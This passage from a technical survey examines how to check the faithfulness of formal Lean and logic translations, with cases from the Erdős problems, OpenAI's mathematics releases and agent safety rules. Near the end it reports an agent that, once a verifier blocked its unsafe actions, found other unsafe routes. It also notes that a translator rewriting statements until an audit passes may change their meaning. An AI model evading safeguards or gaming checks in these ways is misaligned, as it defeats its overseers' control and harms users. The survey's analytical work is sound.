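| Back-translation, compared by shared words, majority | 11% / 73% | 10% / 59% | 17% / 74% |
| Model judge, Qwen alone | 2% / 20% | 2% / 5% | 50% / 1% |
| Model judge, majority | 39% / 1% | 35% / 3% | 73% / 0.1% |

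The check that leaves out the source missed most of the errors on the short sentences of ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, as expected from its design. It rejected almost everything on the long sentences of LongFaithCheck, because the small models nearly always lost some of the content.

FOL-Proof made no mistakes on these altered formulas, but the ProofWriter part of the test seems to have included only sentences it could handle, since FOL-Proof abstained on none of them.

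### Model judges

A model judge compares the sentence and the formula directly. It works on any text, but it may misread the sentence the same way the translator did.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the table above, three judges voting together missed far more errors than Qwen alone, because the other two accepted about half of the altered formulas and could outvote it. The three judges' mistakes also overlapped on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA. If their errors had been independent, their individual miss rates imply that the majority would have missed about 28% of the altered formulas on ProofWriter and 24% on PrOntoQA. It actually missed 39% and 35%. On LongFaithCheck, the majority missed 73%, which is somewhat better than the 83% expected from independent errors but still too many for the vote to be of much use.

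These judges are small and old, and newer ones are better at simple logic. Harder mathematical statements still cause them trouble.

### Fyan's structured audit

Instead of asking for a single verdict, Zhao and colleagues have a model fill in a detailed comparison and leave the verdict to ordinary code. In their system, Fyan, the audit takes four steps:

1. Before seeing any Lean, a model breaks the English statement into its logical parts and supports each with a quotation. A separate call to the model reviews the result.
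2. A program divides both the English structure and the Lean statement into objects, hypotheses and claims.
3. The model pairs the corresponding parts and records how each pair is related.
4. Code grades every pair and gives the whole statement its lowest grade.

A grade of 3 means the parts are the same, and a grade of 2 means they differ only by an obvious conversion. A grade of 1 means there is a real change, supported by an argument from the model, and a grade of 0 means the parts don't match. Fyan accepts grades 2 and 3 by default. If the source requires 0 < x < 1 and the Lean statement has only x > 0, nothing in the Lean statement pairs with x < 1, so the code records an omission even if the model's output doesn't mention one.

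A grade of 1 often means that the Lean statement is more general than the source. In one problem, a number is a ratio of two positive integers, but the Lean version also allows zero and negative rationals. A proof of the Lean statement would also prove the source, but the two statements are different. Fyan can accept such a change if a further Lean proof shows that the new statement implies a more literal one. The literal statement still needs its own audit.

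Zhao and colleagues compared the audit with a one-shot judge on 300 statements, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for both. Experts had labelled half of the statements consistent with their English source and half inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues then relabelled them under a stricter rule, which allows only differences that a reader can immediately see don't change the meaning.

| Labels | Method | Errors missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
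|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One-shot judge | 27 of 150 | 8 of 150 | 88.3% |
| Original | Fyan's audit | 19 of 150 | 39 of 150 | 80.7% |
| Relabelled | One-shot judge | 75 of 206 | 0 of 94 | 75.0% |
| Relabelled | Fyan's audit | 46 of 206 | 10 of 94 | 81.3% |

Under the original labels, the audit caught 8 more errors than the judge but raised 31 more false alarms. Relabelling changed 56 statements from consistent to inconsistent. The audit had rejected 29 of these, so its false alarms fell from 39 to 10.

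Of the 56 statements, 36 were equivalent to the English by an argument that wasn't immediately obvious, 12 relied on an unstated reading or assumption, and only 8 were not equivalent. So the drop in false alarms doesn't mean the experts had overlooked 29 errors. If only those 8 statements had changed labels, the audit would still have had at least 31 false alarms. The stricter rule is also built into the audit, although the judge's prompt contained it too.

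One disputed exercise asks for a proof that every normal operator on a complex inner-product space has a square root. The Lean version adds that the space is finite-dimensional, which the textbook assumes throughout. The experts accepted this translation, but the audit rejected it. The rejection is a false alarm only if a translation may rely on assumptions made elsewhere in the book. Version A of the maximum theorem similarly adds the assumption that the set is non-empty.

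The audit still depends on the model's report. In all 46 cases the audit missed under the new labels, the model had recorded a real difference as an obvious conversion, and the code accepted it.

Zhao and colleagues argue that false alarms do little harm because they only lead to another attempt at translation, whereas a missed error can spread to every later theorem that uses the statement. But a system that keeps rewriting a faithful statement until it passes the audit may change the statement's meaning, as happened with compiler feedback.

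### Aligning phrases and finding every defect

A useful check should also locate the error. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), four experts linked phrases in 460 mathematical statements and their surrounding text to the matching pieces of Lean. They labelled each of the 4,982 links faithful or unfaithful. To capture omissions and additions, a phrase with no counterpart could also count as a link. Eight models then attempted the same task.

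GPT-6 Astra was the best at locating defects, with an F1 score of 47.8%. F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of reported defects that are real, and this version gives partial credit for selecting roughly the right phrase. The model found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty statements, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more, so most of that success came from statements with a single defect. A system that repairs only what such a check reports would often leave other errors in place.

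Many of the missed defects depended on text outside the statement. In a linear algebra textbook, for example, **F** stands for either the real or the complex numbers, and a later exercise relies on this without repeating it. The original Lean version of the exercise in ProofNet, a benchmark of university-level mathematics, covers only the complex numbers. Experts released it as correct, and others later fixed it. GPT-6 Astra failed to link 68.6% of the defects that involved context.

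Feng and colleagues also removed the context from 146 statements. In 85 cases, the remaining text could be read in more than one way, and whether the translation was faithful depended on the reading. The best model identified only 24 of these 85 cases as undecidable (28.2%). A model judge that sees only an isolated sentence may therefore give a confident verdict that the sentence can't support.

### Counterexamples

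FaithformBench counted a translation as unfaithful if a prover refuted it although the source step was true. A program can also look for counterexamples by trying particular values. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a faulty translation that a one-shot judge had accepted. In the source, the first five terms of an arithmetic series, a + kd for k from 0 to 4, add up to 70. The Lean version lacked a pair of brackets, which left kd outside the sum and made the condition 5a + kd = 70. The values a = 28, k = 1 and d = −70 satisfy that condition, but the actual series adds up to −560 with those values of a and d.

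These values expose a faulty hypothesis, which a search for counterexamples to the whole theorem can miss. The search also cannot detect a translation that is true but has the wrong meaning. In another of their examples, the source's hypothesis is that no element is moved by both of two permutations. The Lean version requires every element to be moved by exactly one of them. No permutations satisfy both this requirement and the exercise's other condition, so the theorem is vacuously true and has no counterexample. Testing whether the hypotheses can all hold at once would catch this mistranslation, but not version C of the maximum theorem.

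A failed search is weak evidence because the prover may not be strong enough. If the source might be false, as with a student's proof step, a counterexample to the translated statement may mean that the source is false and the translation is accurate.

### Expected consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh try to catch true but wrong statements by testing what follows from them. Their method, provability fingerprinting, works in four steps:

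1. A program makes a faulty copy of the English statement, for example by swapping two quantifiers or dropping a hypothesis.
2. A language model writes probes, which are statements that should follow from the original but not from the faulty copy, or the reverse.
3. A model translates the probes into Lean, and a prover spends up to 30 seconds on each, testing whether the candidate implies it.
4. A score between 0 and 1 measures how well the results match expectations. The method accepts the candidate at 0.93 or above, rejects it below 0.78, and sends anything in between to a person.

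One faithfulness check reportedly caught 89.6% of unfaithful statements, with 3.0% false alarms, on 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements with known errors. A model judge caught 63.3%.

There is reason to be cautious about these figures. Mohammad and Sheikh say the errors they target leave a statement well formed in Lean. Lean's basic check should therefore have caught none of them, but they report that it caught 41.2%.

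More seriously, the method may be unable to detect a trivial translation. A natural probe for the maximum theorem is that f has an upper bound on K, which should follow from version A but not from the trivial version C. But the probe is itself a theorem, so a prover can show that version C implies it by proving the probe and ignoring version C. The published procedure counts an expected consequence as missing only if the prover refutes the implication, which can't happen when the probe is true. The test would catch a false translation, because a false statement implies everything, but so would trying to prove the translation's negation. Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of faithfulness has the same problem, since it requires only that Lean can prove the two statements equivalent.

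They also give a mathematical guarantee. If each probe has a chance α of exposing an error, then k probes expose it with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

k ≥ (1/α) × ln(1/δ).

For the hardest type of error, they estimate α at 0.31, so a 99% chance of detection takes 15 probes. This assumes that the prover settles every probe, but they estimate that it fails on about 7% of the provable ones. For k probes, that lowers the guaranteed probability of detection to 1 − δ − 0.07k, which is below zero when k is 15, so the check no longer guarantees any chance of detection.

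The method can't detect differences in convention that leave every probe's result unchanged, as Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge. And because a model translates the probes, it may misread a word the same way each time.

### When most rejections are false alarms

Once a translator is good enough, most of a judge's rejections are false alarms. The table shows when this happens for a check that catches 89.6% of unfaithful translations and rejects 3% of faithful ones, however good the translator is. These are the rates reported for fingerprinting. Each row covers 1,000 translations.

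| Unfaithful translations | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of rejections that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 269 | 31 | 21 | 7% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 27 | 23% |
| 30 | 27 | 3 | 29 | 52% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 30 | 77% |

At these rates, most rejections are false alarms when fewer than about 3.2% of translations are unfaithful. For any check that catches nearly all errors, this threshold is close to the check's false-alarm rate.

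In practice the rates will vary. A strong translator's remaining errors are probably subtler than those in a test set, so a check may miss more of them than the table shows.

A rejection can still be a good reason for a person to read the translation. Brunello and colleagues had a model judge sort the formulas in FOLIO and MALLS and propose corrections, then simulated a reviewer who started with the most doubtful ones. FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had read 20% of the entries, compared with 76% when the reviewer read the original formulas in random order. On MALLS, reading 5% was enough to reach 90%. The judge accepted about half of the entries outright, and more than 97% of those were correct. However, the simulated reviewer never made a mistake. Over 40% of the original entries were also wrong, so a person checking the output of a much better translator would spend most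 of the time reading correct formulas.

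## Cases from mathematics, verified software and a commercial checker

Faithfulness checks compare a formal statement with a source text, so they can't detect when the text itself states the wrong problem. In November 2025, an AI system proved a Lean statement that matched a problem published by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem turned out to be much easier than one Erdős and three co-authors had posed the year before his version appeared.

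### Erdős problem 124

Erdős posed thousands of problems across more than a thousand papers, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. When Erdős's wording was unclear, Bloom worked out the most sensible version, as Quanta Magazine reports in *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project restates many of the problems in Lean. The problem a prover is given can therefore differ from the one Erdős intended because of his own wording, Bloom's interpretation or the Lean translation.

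Problem 124 is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Take a few different bases, each at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7, and list the powers of each:

- 3: 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 4: 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 7: 1, 7, 49, 343, …

The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. The bases d must satisfy Σ 1/(d − 1) ≥ 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

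Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the documentation for the Lean statements, now lists two versions.

| | Version that the AI solved | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest power allowed | d⁰, which is 1 | dᵏ, for a chosen k of at least 1 |
| Extra condition | None | No number above 1 divides all the bases |
| Where it comes from | Erdős alone, 1997 | Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, 1996 |

The 1s make the problem easy. Merged in increasing order, the lists begin 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. Suppose sums of the entries so far give every number up to their total, S. If the next entry, x, is at most S + 1, then adding x to those sums extends the range to S + x without a gap. The remaining step is to show that x never exceeds S + 1.

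For each base d, the next unused power is at least x, because x is the smallest entry left. The powers of d already used add up to (next power − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these totals over all the bases gives

S ≥ (x − 1) × Σ 1/(d − 1) ≥ x − 1.

So x is at most S + 1 every time, and the lists can make every positive whole number, not only the large ones. The harder version removes at least the 1s. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the smallest entries are then 3, 4 and 7, so the lists cannot make 5 or 6, and the argument no longer rules out gaps among larger numbers.

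The AI system was Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which also appeared in the textbook audit. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Alexeev describes choosing several open problems by hand, starting Aristotle on a Friday night and waking up to an email with the news that it had solved problem 124.

Nguyễn (2025) asked on the Lean community's forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, whether the AI's solution was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm that the Lean statement was right, and someone had to check that the literature did not already contain a solution. Within a few hours, Bloom answered that the proof was correct for a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source, but that Erdős had asked two versions and the AI had solved the easier one.

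The difference therefore arose in Erdős's own restatement of the problem. Aristotle did not introduce it, and apparently neither did the people who wrote the Lean version. Buzzard mentioned a possible issue with the Lean statement but said he hadn't read it carefully. Alexeev looked into "various issues with the precise statement" and concluded that Aristotle had solved the problem as Erdős listed it in 1997.

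Nobody knows for certain which version Erdős wanted in 1997. Alexeev thinks Erdős probably intended a different formulation. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have miswritten the harder problem, but called this pure speculation. Bloom also pointed out that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

The Lean statement was faithful by the definition used so far, since it matched a text that Erdős had published. An equivalence test or a model judge given only the 1997 text would have correctly accepted it. Bloom noticed the difference because he knew the 1996 paper. The problem's page now has a modified statement.

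### Other faults in the Erdős collection

Alexeev came across enough misformalized problems to sort them into three kinds. He puts problem 124 among the high-level faults, in which a mathematician has missed something about the problem itself. The other two kinds are closer to the Lean errors in the textbook audit:

- A low-level fault is a slip in the code. The Lean version of problem 480 required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. Aristotle found a counterexample that used this slip together with one of Mathlib's default values, like the zero inverse of a matrix that has none.
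- A missing hypothesis is a condition that the author left partly implicit. Two mathematicians had refuted problem 56 in 1994 with a parameter equal to 212. Aristotle refuted the version without the missing condition using parameters as small as 2.

In both cases, people had a reason to be suspicious. Mathematicians had already proved the conjecture in problem 480, so a counterexample meant the Lean statement had to be wrong. For problem 56, the new counterexample was far too simple compared with the one from 1994. An open problem has no known answer to compare with, so a surprisingly short solution may be the only warning.

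Buzzard's other check, a search of the literature, caught different mistakes. Kevin Barreto and then Aristotle solved problem 481, but a mathematician had already solved it in 1982. Barreto and Liam Price also announced an AI solution to problem 333, which Erdős had resolved in a 1977 paper. Lean can't detect this repetition because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

Alexeev found misformalization more common than he had expected, but he gives no rate. The rate among the statements would also differ from the rate among solutions reported in the news, because a prover is much more likely to solve an accidentally easy statement than one that has resisted mathematicians for decades.

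In May 2026, for example, a DeepMind team reported that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems with formal statements, or about 2.5%. Suppose a prover has the same success rate on 950 correctly stated problems, but solves half of another 50 that are easy only because they were misstated. It would solve about 24 of the correctly stated problems and 25 of the misstated ones. Only 5% of the statements would be faulty, but about half of the announced solutions would be to misstated problems. This example is hypothetical and isn't evidence against DeepMind's nine results, but it shows why each announced solution needs its own check.

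### A correct theorem with a different proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. The model's written proof is meant to show that a solution can "blow up", or stop being well behaved. OpenAI also published a Lean proof.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This probably doesn't affect the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

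The mismatch here is between the written argument and the Lean proof, whereas in the Erdős problems the formal statement was in doubt. An AI system given a Lean statement and a written proof usually counts as successful if it produces any Lean proof of that statement that compiles. It may fix a gap in the written proof or use a different argument. The Lean proof then supports the theorem, provided that the statement and its definitions are faithful, but it doesn't support the written argument. A mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate step from the paper would have to check it separately.

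Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that checking an AI's translation in Lean may give no confidence in the original written argument. They support this with a theorem that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this in every case, but many individual programs are easy to judge. Similarly, the theorem rules out a method that works on every text, but it doesn't show that translation must fail on the texts mathematicians usually write. Their examples of actual mistranslations are therefore better evidence about current practice.

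### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes the manuscripts as grouped into 372 families, which can each include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.

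About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have Lean proofs and 216 don't. The percentage excludes the other manuscripts in each family, so it isn't the share of papers that Lean has checked.

OpenAI says some of the unformalized results could contain errors. It describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

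The first errors emerged within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

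These three results probably had no Lean proof. If Lean had checked a proof of a faithful version of the theorem, the result would still have held despite a sign error in the written argument, and OpenAI would only have had to correct the paper.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, and clearer hypotheses and dependencies among the changes. The changes to claims and hypotheses matter for translation even if the proofs were sound. If a paper first claims a result for all groups and then limits it to finite groups, a Lean proof about finite groups would match the revised paper but not the original. Someone therefore has to compare the Lean statement with the paper again after every such change. It is unclear whether any of the 14 had a Lean proof.

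Outside mathematicians have mostly commented on the written papers. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked. His comments don't address how well the Lean statements match the claims in the papers. The withdrawals don't help answer that question, because the known fault was in the mathematics.

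Lean coverage also seems to vary by subject. Infobae reports that Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory, his own field, and found seven that seemed relevant to him and only one that was formally verified. A likely reason is that Lean's library, Mathlib, lacks many of the definitions that number theorists need. In Nguyễn's thread the year before, Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which states that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. Mathlib had a definition of elliptic curves at the time but not of either quantity.

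When Mathlib lacks a definition, the Lean file has to supply its own, and readers have to check that definition too. If a file mistakenly defined both quantities as zero for every curve, a one-line proof could show that they are equal. The theorem would look right to someone who read only its final statement.

Some of the problems may have no independent source to check against. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed some of the problems itself, and OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, a reader can compare the Lean statement with the manuscript, but the same model may have written both. Problem 124 was easier to assess because there was a 1996 paper to check against.

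### Whether checking can keep up

The volume of material has led to a broader objection. In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against formally verifying programs, saying that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing it. DeMillo and Lipton apply that argument to OpenAI's release in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They name specification as one of three basic weaknesses of automated proof and argue that hundreds of unreadable papers will use up the limited attention of the people who could check them.

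The first reactions partly support them. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts. Before the release, Bloom had complained about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human had read or ever would.

But a Lean proof reduces how much people have to read. If the proof is complete, a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip it and check the statement and the definitions behind it. These are usually much shorter than the proof, though checking them may require an expert. The objection is stronger for the 58% of main results that have no Lean proof, and for readers who want to understand why a theorem is true.

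### Specifications for software agents

A formal statement can also describe what a program is allowed to do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies related to specifying and enforcing rules for agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task by choosing a series of actions. A verifier checks the planned actions against a rule that someone has translated into logic.

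One of their example rules requires an agent to authenticate before it accesses data. Suppose an agent plans to call the `read` tool and then the `authenticate` tool, which is the wrong order. The table shows how three translations of the rule would treat this plan.

| Translation | Verdict on the plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No `read` happens before the first `authenticate` | Rejected | The translation is faithful |
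| An `authenticate` happens at some point | Accepted | The translation is too weak, because it ignores the order |
| No `fetch` happens before the first `authenticate` | Accepted | The rule is vacuous, because no tool has the name `fetch` |

The last translation is especially easy to overlook because, as with symbol drift, its logic is right and only a name is wrong.

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe. Their main figure comes from one benchmark, where only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into the planning language PDDL had the correct meaning. A PDDL description sets out the starting situation, the possible actions and the goal, and a planning program then looks for a series of actions that reaches the goal.

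This figure is a poor guide to AI-written software specifications in general, because it comes from a single benchmark and describing a planning problem is a different task from stating what a program must do. The review gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, so further studies are likely to produce substantially different numbers.

A formal rule can also be faithful to its written source and still fail to achieve its purpose. In one study covered by the review, a system blocked 94% of an agent's unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly, because it found other unsafe ways to proceed. The system enforced its rules on single actions, but users would have wanted the whole task done safely. As with problem 124, comparing the two versions of the rule would not have revealed the failure.

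### From single cases to rates

Problem 124 shows that a valid Lean proof can settle an easier question than the one mathematicians cared about, and the Navier–Stokes comparison shows that a Lean proof can differ from the paper it accompanies. Neither case helps estimate how often such failures happen, because people chose to examine them for being famous or surprising. Obscure results have fewer readers, so many of the mistakes in them may go unnoticed.

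To estimate an error rate, researchers need to know how many statements they examined as well as how many were wrong. In Nguyễn's thread, Joseph Myers proposed running an AI system on everything in Formal Conjectures as of a fixed date and reporting every success, failure and faulty statement found. Similarly, Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

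Experts could check the formalized manuscripts by comparing a random sample of the Lean statements with the corresponding claims in the papers. The sample would have to be fairly large. If they checked 30 of the roughly 156 formalized main results and found nothing wrong, the 95% upper confidence limit would still be about 13 unfaithful statements in the whole set, or 8%.
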